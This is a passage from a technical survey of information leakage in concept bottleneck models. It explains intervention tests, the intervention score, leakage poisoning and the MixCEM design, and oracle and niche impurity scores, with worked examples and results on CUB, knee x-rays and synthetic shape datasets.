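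For soft concepts, the replacement values are 0 and 1. Logit concepts need typical low and high scores instead, so Koh and colleagues set an absent concept to the 5th percentile of the encoder's logits for that concept over the training data, and a present one to the 95th. If the logits run from −8 to 6, the replacements might be −7 and 5.

The percentile rule works less well for rare concepts. Koh and colleagues kept every CUB attribute that at least 10 of the 200 species have, so the rarest ones are present in only about 5% of the images. For these attributes, the 95th percentile used as the replacement for "present" is about the lowest value the encoder outputs for any bird with the attribute, even if it ranks all the images correctly. A poor response to the correction may then be due to the rule rather than the model.

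### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers often correct the concepts one at a time, or in groups such as all the wing colours, and plot accuracy against the number corrected. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, which reflects both encoder errors and leaked information. It ends at the label predictor's accuracy on true concepts, regardless of the order of the corrections.

The slope shows how much each further correction helps, and it depends heavily on the order in which concepts are corrected. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing the next concept on CUB. Halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. The slope also depends on how many mistakes there are to correct.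 On synthetic data, halving the error took 17 corrections when the inputs were very noisy and 2 when they were moderately noisy. A flatter curve is therefore poor evidence of leakage unless the compared models have similar encoders and use the same order.

A falling curve is more informative, because it means the label predictor is losing information it had used. Parisini and colleagues show this on a synthetic task with two concepts, where the label is 1 if either is present. They trained a hard model and two soft ones, with λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. The hard model's accuracy rose with each correction, and the models with more leakage responded worse to the corrections.

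Some researchers also take a steady rise in accuracy as concepts are corrected as evidence that little has leaked. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes this argument for CBMs trained with a penalty on the information in their concept values. Their accuracy on CUB rose with every corrected group of concepts. Hard models in the same comparison started far lower and gained little from the first few corrections, but reached high accuracy once most concepts were correct. Judging by the first few corrections alone would rank the hard models as less faithful, although their binary values leave less room for leakage.

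### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues introduced these experiments to show that people could correct a model's mistakes, and did not present them as a test for leakage. On the knee x-rays, whose concepts are grades, they replaced each predicted grade with the radiologist's. They chose the order of the corrections in advance by measuring how much correcting each concept helped on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

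Before any correction, the independent model had the highest error of the three (0.435, against 0.418 for both the sequential and joint models), but it had the lowest once all ten concepts were corrected. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since a full intervention gives the independent model's label predictor the kind of input it was trained on, while the other two were trained on the encoder's outputs, which have a different distribution.

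Substituting true concepts did not reduce the error when joint training gave the concepts too little supervision. A joint x-ray model trained with λ = 0.01, instead of the usual 1, had a slightly higher error with true concepts than with its own predicted ones. The CUB bird models normally used λ = 0.01, but the two values are not comparable because the x-ray models minimise squared error on ten grades and the bird models minimise cross-entropy on 112 binary attributes.

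The bird models improved substantially under intervention, except for the joint model, though the version of it that passes on probabilities instead of logits did improve. The independent model again responded best. Koh and colleagues corrected the attributes in groups and in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird, and they had to correct several groups to see a large gain.

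This last result has two plausible explanations. Logits can carry more extra information, so the joint model may have lost more of it when true values replaced its predictions. The percentile rule applies only to logits, and Koh and colleagues suspect that it also contributed. The experiment changed the form of the concept values and the replacement rule together, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

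A model can respond weakly to intervention even without leakage. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor of the x-ray models with a linear one, intervention helped less, even though accuracy before intervention was about the same. This also happened with independent training, which gives the label predictor no chance to learn to use a leak. They could not explain the result. Perhaps a linear predictor cannot represent how the concepts combine into a grade, which would matter little while the concept values are noisy but more once they are exact.

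### Why CUB is easy to pass

The usual concept labels for CUB are majority votes for each species, so the tester has to look up a photograph's species to find its "true" concepts. A full intervention thus gives the label predictor the same 112 binary values for every bird of a species. Eight would be enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. Parisini and colleagues found that a label predictor trained on the true concepts identifies every species from all 112 attributes and 83.6% from just 22. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, correcting all the concepts reduced the species error to 0%.

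A rising curve on CUB therefore shows mainly that the label predictor can recognise these codes. The predictor can still use leaked information whenever the encoder supplies it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* that the attributes are also highly correlated. As a result, a predictor that has learned to ignore some of them may get the same information from others.

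The same test would be hard to pass with the original per-image labels, because the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on those labels classified only 37.5% of the birds correctly. A joint model that is right for 80% of the birds would therefore lose about half its accuracy or more under full intervention. Such a model leaks heavily when measured against the per-image labels, but may not leak at all when measured against the majority votes. Results on CUB are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which labels they substituted.

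### The intervention score

Final accuracy can be low simply because the true concepts do not determine the label. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference, a label predictor of the same design that they train separately on true concepts. The intervention score is

S_int = accuracy of the reference predictor − the tested model's accuracy when given true concepts.

A score of 0 means that the model's own label predictor, when given true concepts, does as well as a label predictor trained on them. A positive score means that the model's own predictor does worse.

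The subtraction accounts for two limits unrelated to how the model learned its concepts. The first is an incomplete concept set. In a synthetic task with three weakly correlated concepts, the label is 1 if at least two are present. Without the third concept, the reference predictor reached only 78.6%, so a model that ends at 78% has lost almost nothing, although its accuracy looks poor next to 100%. The second limit is a label predictor that is too simple. After Parisini and colleagues made the same task nonlinear, a linear reference predictor reached 68.7% even with all three concepts. If the linear predictors in the x-ray experiments were weaker for the same reason, the subtraction would account for that too.

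In the running example, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which reveals the leak. The true concepts contain no information about the label, so the reference predictor also scores 50%, and S_int is 0 despite the leak.

S_int does detect a leak if the true concepts are useful and the label predictor uses the leak instead. Suppose the label in the running example always equals the second concept, and the small steps in the first concept's value still encode the label. If the label predictor uses only the first value, replacing that value with an exact zero or one makes it predict the first concept, which is right half the time. The reference predictor uses the second concept and is always right, so S_int is 50 points. But S_int is 0 for a label predictor that uses only the second value, even with the same encoder and leak.

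The score is also 0 by construction for any independently trained model, because its label predictor and the reference are trained in the same way. This includes the hard model at the end of the previous section, whose encoder errors raised its accuracy from 60% to 65%. Substituting the true concepts lowers its accuracy back to 60%, but S_int remains 0.

### Gains that hide leakage and losses without it

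The change in accuracy and S_int can both mislead, in either direction. These four models are invented to make S_int fail, so they show what is possible and not how often it happens:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reference | S_int | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | Yes |
| Error-prone encoder | 80% | 90% | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar values | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 points | No |
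| Ignored concept | 80% | 80% | 100% | 20 points | No |

The error-prone encoder shows how a gain in accuracy can hide a leak. Its only concept agrees with the label for 90% of the inputs, and the encoder gets the concept wrong for a random 30%. For another random selection of 40% of the inputs, the concept value contains a code for the label, such as 0.02 or 0.04 instead of 0. The remaining values are exactly 0 or 1. The label predictor is always right when there is a code. Otherwise it repeats the concept value and is right 66% of the time, so its overall accuracy is about 80%.

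After the intervention, every value is a correct 0 or 1, and accuracy rises to 90%. Losing the code lowers accuracy by about 14 points, and correcting the encoder's errors raises it by 24. A tester who sees only the net gain of 10 points would conclude that the model uses its concept as intended.

The tester can separate the two effects by using only inputs whose concepts the encoder already predicts correctly, which leaves no errors to correct. On these inputs, replacing the predicted concepts with their true labels lowers the same model's accuracy from 94% to 90%. Shin and colleagues selected CUB inputs this way for a different purpose, to check whether the intervention procedure itself does damage.

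The model tested on values it wasn't trained on is the ten-concept example from the previous section. Its label predictor was trained on concept values of 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose half the images have no concept and the other half have exactly one. When exact zeros and ones replace the predicted values, the model always predicts label 0 and is right half the time, so S_int is 50 points even though there is no leakage.

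The remedy is to substitute values the encoder typically gives, as the percentile rule does for logits. Using 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0 and 1 restores accuracy to 100%. This would not help in the running example, because the label there is independent of the true concepts, so no rule based only on them can predict it.

The last model fails even though its label predictor has seen all the values before. The label always equals concept A, but the encoder predicts A correctly for only 60% of the inputs, with random errors. Concept B agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the encoder always predicts it correctly. A label predictor trained on these outputs does best to follow B and ignore A, because the predictions of A are too unreliable to outweigh B. After the intervention, A is always correct, but the predictor still follows B and stays at 80% accuracy, while the reference uses A and reaches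 100%. Koh and colleagues present it as an advantage of sequential training that the label predictor can adapt to how well the encoder predicts each concept.

These effects make poor results on real data hard to interpret. On SkinCon, a set of images of skin diseases, Shin and colleagues found that intervention increased the error of sequential and joint models, no matter how they chose which concepts to correct. With every concept corrected, the average error was still about 29%. They suspect that the concept set is too limited, and consider leakage a possible reason for the increase. They also point out that only independent training fits the label predictor to the true concept labels, which would explain part of the difference between the training methods even if there were no leakage.

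*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm of an intervention as the average task loss after it minus the average task loss before it. This measure replaces accuracy with loss in the raw before-and-after comparison, so it can also detect a fall in confidence that leaves the predicted label unchanged. It uses no reference predictor, and as with the change in accuracy, correcting encoder errors can mask the loss of leaked information.

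Verghese and colleagues tested models with a side channel on CUB, using 80 sets of 50 concepts. Without any special training, replacing every predicted concept with its true value increased the average loss by 0.0198, and the increase tended to be larger for less complete sets. They suggest that the intervention can produce combinations the label predictor has never seen, because it changes the concept values but not the side channel, and that the label predictor may also have learned to rely on the encoder's errors. An unfamiliar combination can increase the loss even if the concept values contain no extra information. Partial corrections raise the same problem because they mix true values with predicted ones.

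### When the "true" labels are wrong

Some CUB annotations, treated as correct so far, describe things that the photograph does not show. Koh and colleagues say in their main text that they replaced a concept's value only if the body part was visible, but in their appendix they say that they set the concepts of hidden parts to 0. Shin and colleagues tested the second method on photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so the intervention should have had no effect, but the species error rose to more than seven times its original value. Setting "black wings" to 0 for a black tern whose wings are hidden points to another species, because black terns have black wings.

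Majority votes cause the opposite problem when they replace a correct observation with a false one and improve the prediction. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that replacing the predicted underparts color for these lighter birds reduces the species error only if the new value is the majority's "black". A person who looked at the photograph and entered "white" could make the prediction worse. In these cases, the improvement from using the test labels depends on an error in those labels.

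The x-ray concept labels also contain information about the grade being predicted. For eight of the ten concepts, radiologists assessed only participants who had at least grade 2, on the original scale from 0 to 4, in one knee at some point in the study. Everyone else received zeros. If an encoder correctly detects a small bone spur in an unassessed participant, the intervention replaces that prediction with a zero, which indicates to the label predictor that the grade is low. Part of the improvement that Koh and colleagues measured may come from this rule. The labels for every concept except joint space narrowing also come from a single radiologist's reading, so some of the corrections may be wrong.

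### How much a poor or a good result proves

Parisini and colleagues judge the test to have perfect specificity and poor sensitivity. Perfect specificity would mean no false alarms, or in their words, that "leakage has always occurred when intervention performance is poor". Poor sensitivity means that good intervention performance does not rule leakage out.

Their second claim is well supported. The test misses leakage if correcting concept errors raises accuracy more than removing the leak lowers it, if the true concepts are too uninformative for S_int to register a loss, or if the label predictor can use both the leak and the named concepts. The test also cannot distinguish concepts-task leakage from interconcept leakage or show which concept is responsible. Parisini and colleagues found that models that represent each concept by a vector can leak heavily and still reach an S_int of 0.

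Perfect specificity is too strong a claim. The model with unfamiliar values and the model with an ignored concept both have a positive S_int without any leakage, and accuracy also falls in the first. Incorrect annotations can also lower accuracy, as in the example of the black tern's hidden wings. The claim is more plausible for Parisini and colleagues' synthetic data, where the annotations are correct by construction and the models they examined most closely predicted over 99% of the concepts correctly. A label predictor is then unlikely to ignore a concept as unreliable. Even there, unfamiliar values could cause a poor result, since a predicted concept can be on the correct side of 0.5 and still be far from 0 or 1.

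On real data, a fall in accuracy is good evidence of leakage if the annotations describe what is in the image and the fall persists when the tester substitutes the encoder's typical values and uses only inputs whose concepts the encoder predicted correctly. A positive S_int without a fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because a label predictor that has adapted to an unreliable encoder produces the same result. Two models can predict the concepts and the task equally well and still respond very differently to the true labels, so intervention results add information that accuracy alone does not provide.

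## Models whose leakage shows only under intervention

The usual check on a trained network is its accuracy on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. This check exposes a network that has only memorised its training examples. It can miss leakage, because the leaked signal is a regular pattern that the encoder also produces for new inputs of the same kind.

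### Why held-out data misses leakage

In the running example, a new image without the first concept gets a value of 0.01 or 0.09, depending on its label, as in training. The label predictor has learned which value goes with which label, so task accuracy on held-out data is 100%. Concept accuracy is also 100%, because both values are below the threshold of 0.5, and the values for images with the concept, 0.91 and 0.99, are above it. AUC is 1 because both of those values are higher than 0.01 and 0.09. The average loss for this concept is 0.052, the same as in training, and looks like ordinary uncertainty.

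The only warning sign is that the model's task accuracy of 100% is higher than the true concepts allow. That sign disappears if the concept set is complete, as in the variant where the label always equals the second concept but the label predictor uses only the code in the first concept's value. A predictor trained on the true concepts then also reaches 100%, so comparing the two accuracies does not reveal the leakage.

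An intervention breaks the code by replacing 0.01 and 0.09 with the same value. A distribution shift, a systematic difference between the test and training inputs, can break it without an intervention. Suppose a new camera raises the two low values by 0.08. Images without the concept now get 0.09 if their label is 0 and 0.17 if it is 1, and both values still correctly indicate that the concept is absent. But the label predictor has learned to switch from label 0 to label 1 somewhere between 0.01 and 0.09, so it will probably assign label 1 to all of these images and be right half the time.

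### Equal accuracy, unequal response

Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of trained models with nearly identical accuracy to show how little can be learned about leakage from accuracy. They compared the models' S_int, which measures how far a model falls short of the reference predictor when both receive true concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
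| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

TabularToy is the synthetic task from the previous section in which the label is 1 if at least two of three weakly correlated concepts are present. The other two datasets contain computer-generated pictures. Each dSprites picture shows a flat shape, whose size and position vary, and each 3dshapes picture shows a solid object in front of a coloured wall.

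Both 3dshapes models have concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When given the true concepts, one still matches the reference predictor, while the other scores 67.4 points lower, so its accuracy is at most 32.6%. The second model's encoder had made almost no mistakes, so the substitution changed little except how far the concept values lay from 0 and 1. Full intervention here therefore amounts to binarizing the concepts while leaving the label predictor unchanged. At least 67 points of the model's accuracy depended on the values' distances from 0 and 1.

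On TabularToy, the model with the poor intervention score predicts both the concepts and the task very slightly better, so choosing between the two models by accuracy would select the wrong one. This comparison is less clean than the others because one model uses soft concepts and the other uses logit concepts, which need different replacement values. In the dSprites and 3dshapes pairs, both models use the same form of concept value and differ in how heavily training weighted the concepts.

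In all three datasets, the concepts determine the label, so leakage can only let one concept value carry information that the label predictor would otherwise have to combine from several. This is enough to make the predictor fail when true concept values replace the learned ones.

Unfamiliar replacement values can also cause a poor S_int, and the table alone doesn't rule this out. However, Parisini and colleagues' mutual-information scores, which need no substitution, also indicate more leakage in the second model of each pair, so leakage is the more likely explanation. The researchers selected the pairs for their similar accuracy, so the table shows that such models exist but not how common they are.

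A plot of the concept values can show the difference. Parisini and colleagues plotted them for the task in which the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present. In the hard model, the encoder's values for the first concept lay near 0 and 1, apart from a cluster near 0.5 for inputs it could not classify confidently. In the soft model with λ = 1, the values also varied with the second concept and the label, although concept accuracy was essentially the same as in the hard model. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of values looked more like the label's than the concept's. Concept AUC distinguished the first two models in this simple case, but it differs by at most 0.003 for the pairs in the table, so it is no more useful there than accuracy.

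### Two experiments with simple shapes

In two earlier experiments on dSprites, reported in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues broke the code once by intervention and once by a shift in the data. Each picture contains a square, an ellipse or a heart. The five concepts are whether the shape is a heart and which half of the possible range each of its size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position falls in. The label, one of eight, depends on size and horizontal position for squares and ellipses, and on rotation and vertical position for hearts. The five concepts therefore determine the label, and only three of them are needed for any one picture.

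For the intervention experiment, the researchers trained one model with soft concepts and one with logit concepts. The two models reached fairly similar concept and task accuracy. The researchers then corrected concepts in random order, using the usual replacement values for each model. Each correction tended to improve the soft model's predictions and worsen the logit model's, even though the logit model had started with higher accuracy.

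The two models differed in their replacement rule as well as their concept values, a confound that also affected Koh and colleagues' bird models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues addressed it with a control where both models used logits and the same rule. The encoders had the same capacity, but one label predictor had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and the other had layers of 8 and 4. Concept accuracy was similar, and the model with the larger predictor was about 4% more accurate on the task. Interventions helped that model and hurt the other.

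The replacement rule alone can't explain this difference, since both models used it. More likely, a very small predictor can't easily compute the label from five clean concepts, so joint training rewards the encoder for doing part of the computation and passing on the result. The researchers did not train predictors of each size on the true concepts, so it is unclear how accurate the small one could have been without leakage. But the small predictor's accuracy was lower after the replacement than before, which means it had been using information that the replacement values did not contain.

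The second experiment changed the data and left the concept values alone. The background of a random 75% of the training pictures was set to a brightness of 0.1 times the label's number, so label 0 kept a black background and label 7 got a fairly light grey one. A model trained on these pictures had higher task accuracy on validation data than an identical model trained on the originals, and similar concept accuracy. On clean test pictures, it predicted the concepts about as well as the other model but the label much less accurately.

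This combination is hard to explain without leakage. The label depends only on the concepts, and the encoder predicted the concepts correctly. Clean pictures were not new to the model either, since a quarter of its training pictures had no added colour. Any information about the background had to pass through the concept values, because the label predictor receives nothing else. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the concept values encoded the background colour, and their impurity scores, discussed in the next section, were higher for this model. Validation accuracy was misleading here, because it was higher for the model that had learned the shortcut.

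### Codes that separately trained models share

An informal experiment on CUB suggests that accuracy may not collapse when a tester combines one model's encoder with another model's label predictor. It would collapse if every training run produced its own arbitrary code, so a tester without concept labels may not be able to rely on this swap to disrupt the code.

The experiment used per-image concept labels instead of majority votes, which means joint training can gain more from leakage. Joint models identified about 70% of the test birds and sequential models about 40%. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, joint models dropped to about 15% and sequential models to about 30%.

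The experimenter then passed the concept values from one joint model to the label predictor of a separately trained joint model. Throughout training, this predictor was almost as accurate as it was with its own encoder's values. The two models had learned to put the extra information in the same places at about the same speed. With dropout in only one of the models, accuracy after the exchange was lower but still far above that of a sequential model. Accuracy also fell gradually as the difference between the two models' concept supervision weights grew, and it was low when the difference was large.

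A label predictor from a sequential model did better with the joint models' concept values than with those of its own encoder, although it had never trained on the joint models' values. Joint encoders must therefore pass on part of the extra information by changing which concepts they rate as present, in a way that a predictor can use without learning a special code. The joint and sequential models' values also tended to differ most for concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present. Such concepts carry little information themselves, so encoders can use their values to pass on other information.

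The two models probably share a code because they started from the same network, pretrained on the image collection ImageNet. Only the layers that predict concepts and species started from random values. When the experimenter trained both networks from scratch, the codes no longer matched. This comparison is weak, because the models trained from scratch were also far less accurate and may not have learned stable concepts. Still, if two models come from the same pretrained network, good accuracy after exchanging their concept values is no evidence that those values are free of leakage.

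### How leaked information spoils corrections on shifted inputs

In an ordinary CBM, a full intervention removes the leak completely. Some newer designs keep extra information flowing even then, because it makes up for missing concepts. A concept embedding model (CEM), for example, computes two vectors from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

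concept vector = p × "present" vector + (1 − p) × "absent" vector.

An intervention sets p to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. But that vector still depends on the photograph and can contain anything the encoder put into it.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, show that this extra information can become harmful when the input changes. If noise or blur distorts the vectors, they no longer resemble those the label predictor was trained on, and correcting the concepts doesn't repair them. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. In their main test, they set up to 10% of an image's colour values to the minimum or maximum (salt-and-pepper noise), then correct concepts in random order.

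Their results on CUB include a useful comparison between two versions of a post-hoc CBM, a design that turns an already trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model. One version has a side channel and the other does not. The table gives the share of birds each model identified:

| Model | Clean, none corrected | Noisy, none corrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
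| Ordinary CBM | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with side channel | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Adding noise to a photograph doesn't change the bird's true concepts, so once all the concepts are correct, any large accuracy gap between clean and noisy photographs must come from other information reaching the label predictor. Neither model without a side channel shows such a gap. In the post-hoc CBM, the side channel raises accuracy by about 5 points on clean photographs and lowers it by more than 33 on noisy ones. The ordinary CBM recovers steadily and already identifies 77.6% of the noisy birds when 40% of the concept groups are corrected.

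This comparison also suggests a way to test models that are supposed to use extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that after any set of corrections, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. They call this bounded intervenability. If the corrected concepts alone allow 60% accuracy and the model reaches only 40%, the other information it receives is lowering its accuracy overall. Training a separate classifier for every combination of corrections is impractical, so they approximate the best one with a single network trained to handle missing concepts.

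They applied this standard to datasets of birds, animals, faces and small everyday images, and randomly removed concepts from two of them. CUB kept 22 of its 112 concepts, and AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal species, kept 9 of 85. On clean bird images with the reduced concept set, an ordinary CBM reached 56.5% accuracy and a CEM reached 74.4%, so the extra information added about 18 points. With noise, however, CEMs and the other existing models that compensate for missing concepts often fell below the limit, even with the corrections.

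Even without noise, jointly trained logit models became less accurate on both reduced datasets as the researchers corrected more concepts. This repeats the dSprites result on real photographs. Unlike the dSprites concepts, however, the reduced concept sets do not fully determine the label, so the logits may have contained information that substituting true concepts could not restore.

### Limiting the damage with MixCEM

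Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), tries to use the extra information on familiar inputs and drop it on unfamiliar ones. Like a CEM, it has a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept. But it splits each vector into a global part, which is the same for every input, and a residual part, which depends on the input:

vector = global part + (1 − H(p)) × residual part.

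H(p) is the entropy of the predicted concept, in bits. It is 1 when the encoder gives the concept a probability of 0.5, and 0 when that probability is 0 or 1. The model keeps about 92% of the residual at p = 0.99, 28% at p = 0.8, and none at p = 0.5. The method assumes that concept predictions become less certain on shifted inputs, which the researchers observed for noisy CUB photographs. After training, they recalibrate the probabilities on validation data so that an overconfident encoder does not let too much of the residual through.

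Training adds a third term to the usual concept and task losses. It measures how well the label predictor does given only the global parts, selected according to the true concepts. This gives the global parts as much information about the label as they can hold and prepares the predictor for inputs whose residuals are missing. Training also drops residuals at random. When the third term had a small weight, the model responded worse to interventions on both clean and noisy images.

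Among models that compensate for missing concepts, MixCEM was the only one whose accuracy on noisy images usually stayed near or above the limit set by the corrected concepts. The exceptions were the everyday images and, briefly, the faces. The researchers blame noisy concept labels, which came from an automatic image–text model for the everyday images and from subjective human judgements for the faces. MixCEM's largest advantage was on the reduced animal dataset, where it improved on the accuracy of a CEM by up to about 48% and on that of an IntCEM, a CEM trained explicitly to handle interventions, by about 41%.

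Without corrections, MixCEM's benefit was modest. With the reduced bird concepts and noise in 5% of the values, it identified 29.7% of the birds, compared with 24.1% for a CEM. Both identified about 74% on clean photographs. Above a noise level of 10%, MixCEM had no lead until someone corrected its concepts. It is therefore better described as correctable under noise than as resistant to it.

The advantage extended to other shifts. When the researchers shrank the images to a quarter of their size and corrected all the concepts, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than CEMs and IntCEMs. It also outperformed them when the images were blurred, rotated or rescaled. In another test, models trained to add handwritten digits were given photographs of house numbers. With all available concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above the CEM's, but only 7 above the IntCEM's and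 3 above ProbCBM's. ProbCBM represents concepts probabilistically and replaces them with fixed averages during an intervention. The CEM performed poorly on this task in general, so the 31-point gap probably overstates how much poisoning MixCEM prevented.

TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with artificial backgrounds, is a harder case for a gate that depends on uncertainty. Each species has one type of background in training and a different one in testing. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear on aircraft carriers in training and in saunas in testing. With the reduced concept set and all concepts corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 points better than IntCEM on the new backgrounds. With the full concept set and no corrections, however, ordinary CBMs and ProbCBMs did better than MixCEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept representations block information about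 the background, which MixCEM's residuals can still carry. An entropy-based gate offers little protection if the encoder remains confident about the bird while the residual encodes the background.

MixCEM is also slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs, by at most about 2 points compared with the best concept-based model, and needs more parameters than a CEM. The researchers identify two remaining weaknesses. With an incomplete concept set, correcting every concept does not always restore the accuracy the model would have had on a clean image. And if an image is so distorted that even an expert cannot recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and the harmful information may still get through.

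## Oracle and niche impurity scores

Interventions reveal leakage only through its effect on the label predictor. Impurity scores instead measure how well each learned concept value predicts concepts other than its own, without using the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the oracle impurity score (OIS), which measures extra information in single concept values, and the niche impurity score (NIS), which measures extra information spread over several. Both need concept labels for the test data, but not task labels.

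### Why the true concepts are the baseline

Mahinpei and colleagues had already measured how well one concept's value predicts another concept on artificial data with independent concepts, where any AUC above 0.5 means that the value contains extra information. Real concepts are rarely independent, so even an encoder that reproduced the true labels perfectly would often score above 0.5. Suppose the true label for black wings predicts a black tail with an AUC of 0.85. An AUC of 0.95 from the learned wing value would then be a sign of extra information about the tail, but an AUC of 0.85 would not.

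Many existing metrics come from disentanglement learning, which tries to make each internal value of a network represent one independent factor of the data. These metrics penalise any dependence between concepts, so on a dataset like CUB, where the true labels are correlated, they can penalise an encoder for reproducing those labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure only how far the dependence between concepts departs from the dependence between the true labels.

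In one experiment, a soft model and a logit model trained on three independent concepts had almost the same accuracy, but the logit model's concept values were noticeably more correlated with one another.

### The purity matrix and the oracle impurity score

The purity matrix is a table with a row and a column for each of the k concepts. The entry in row i and column j is the AUC for predicting the true concept j from the learned value of concept i. To compute an entry, the tester trains a small helper network on 80% of the test data and measures its AUC on the other 20%. The default helper has one hidden layer of 32 units and trains for 25 epochs. It is nonlinear, so it can in principle find codes that no single cut-off would reveal.

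The tester then fills in a second matrix in the same way, with the true labels in place of the learned values. The score compares the two:

OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(Ĉ, C) − π(C, C)‖,

where π(Ĉ, C) is the matrix for the learned values, π(C, C) is the matrix for the true labels, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so no entry of the difference exceeds 0.5 and the norm is at most k/2. The factor 2/k therefore keeps OIS between 0 and 1.

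In the running example, the matrix for the true concept labels has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, because the two concepts are independent. The small steps in the first learned value encode the task label, which is unrelated to the second concept, so they don't help predict that concept. The matrix for the learned values is therefore identical, and OIS is 0 even though the first value leaks a full bit about the task label.

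If the small steps encode the second concept instead, the first value is 0.01 when both concepts are absent, 0.09 when only the second is present, 0.91 when only the first is, and 0.99 when both are. The AUC for predicting the second concept from the first value rises from 0.5 to 1. The difference between the matrices has only one nonzero entry, 0.5, so OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5.

OIS can also detect leakage about the label if the label depends on the concepts. For example, if the label always equals the second concept, anything that encodes the label also encodes that concept, and OIS is again 0.5. This helps on datasets such as TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes, whose concepts determine the label. With an incomplete concept set, OIS can miss leaked information about the part of the label that the labelled concepts don't determine, which is the information that improves accuracy most.

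A leak in a few concepts also has little effect on the score if the concept set is large. If one value perfectly encodes one other independent concept and nothing else leaks, OIS is 1/k, which is 0.5 with two concepts but less than 0.01 with the 112 concepts of CUB. The purity matrix still shows where the leak is, although filling in its off-diagonal entries for CUB requires training 12,432 helper networks.

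### The niche impurity score

Leaked information can be spread over several learned values so that none of them reveals it alone. Suppose there are three independent fair-coin concepts, the label is 1 if exactly one of the last two is present, and the small steps in the first learned value encode the label. The label alone doesn't help predict the second concept, so OIS is 0. But the label and the third concept together determine the second, so the first and third learned values predict it perfectly.

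NIS looks for such combinations. For each concept it sets aside the learned values that are obviously related to it, called the concept's niche, and tests how well the remaining values predict the concept:

1. For every pair of a learned value and a true concept, compute the absolute correlation, which runs from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1.
2. Choose a threshold β. A concept's niche contains every learned value whose correlation with that concept is greater than β.
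3. Predict each concept from the values outside its niche, and average the AUCs over all concepts.
4. Repeat for β = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and average the results, giving the first and last half the weight of the others.

The classifier in the third step is a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and it receives only the values outside the niche. (The paper's formal definition masks these values, but its explanation makes clear that they are the classifier's only input.) A result of 0.5 means that they contain no usable information about the concept.

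In the running example, the first value has a correlation of 0.996 with its own concept, the second has a correlation of 1 with its own, and neither is correlated with the other concept. At every threshold below 1, the classifier must therefore predict each concept from the other concept's value, so the AUC is 0.5. At a threshold of 1, both niches are empty, so the classifier receives both values and the AUC is 1. The NIS is 0.5125, the same as for an encoder that reproduces the true concepts exactly, so this score also fails to detect the leaked label information.

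If the small steps encode the second concept instead, the first value's correlation with that concept is only 0.09. The first value is therefore in the second concept's niche at thresholds of 0 and 0.05. From 0.10 upwards, it is outside the niche and predicts the second concept perfectly. The AUC for the first concept stays at 0.5 until the last threshold, and NIS is 0.7375. In the example with three concepts, where OIS is 0, NIS is about 0.84.

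### A test on hand-built concept values

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed concept values by hand to check the scores against a known answer. They drew 3,000 samples of five concepts, each recording the sign of a normally distributed variable, with a correlation of 0.25 between every pair of variables. In the clean version, an absent concept gets a random value between 0 and 0.05, and a present one gets a random value between 0.95 and 1. In the impure version, they divided both ranges into 16 equal parts, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and took the value from the matching part. Every value is on the correct side of 0.5 in both versions, but in the impure version a single value determines all five concepts.

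| Score | Clean values | Impure values |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| NIS | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| Mutual information gap | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99% | 99.50% |

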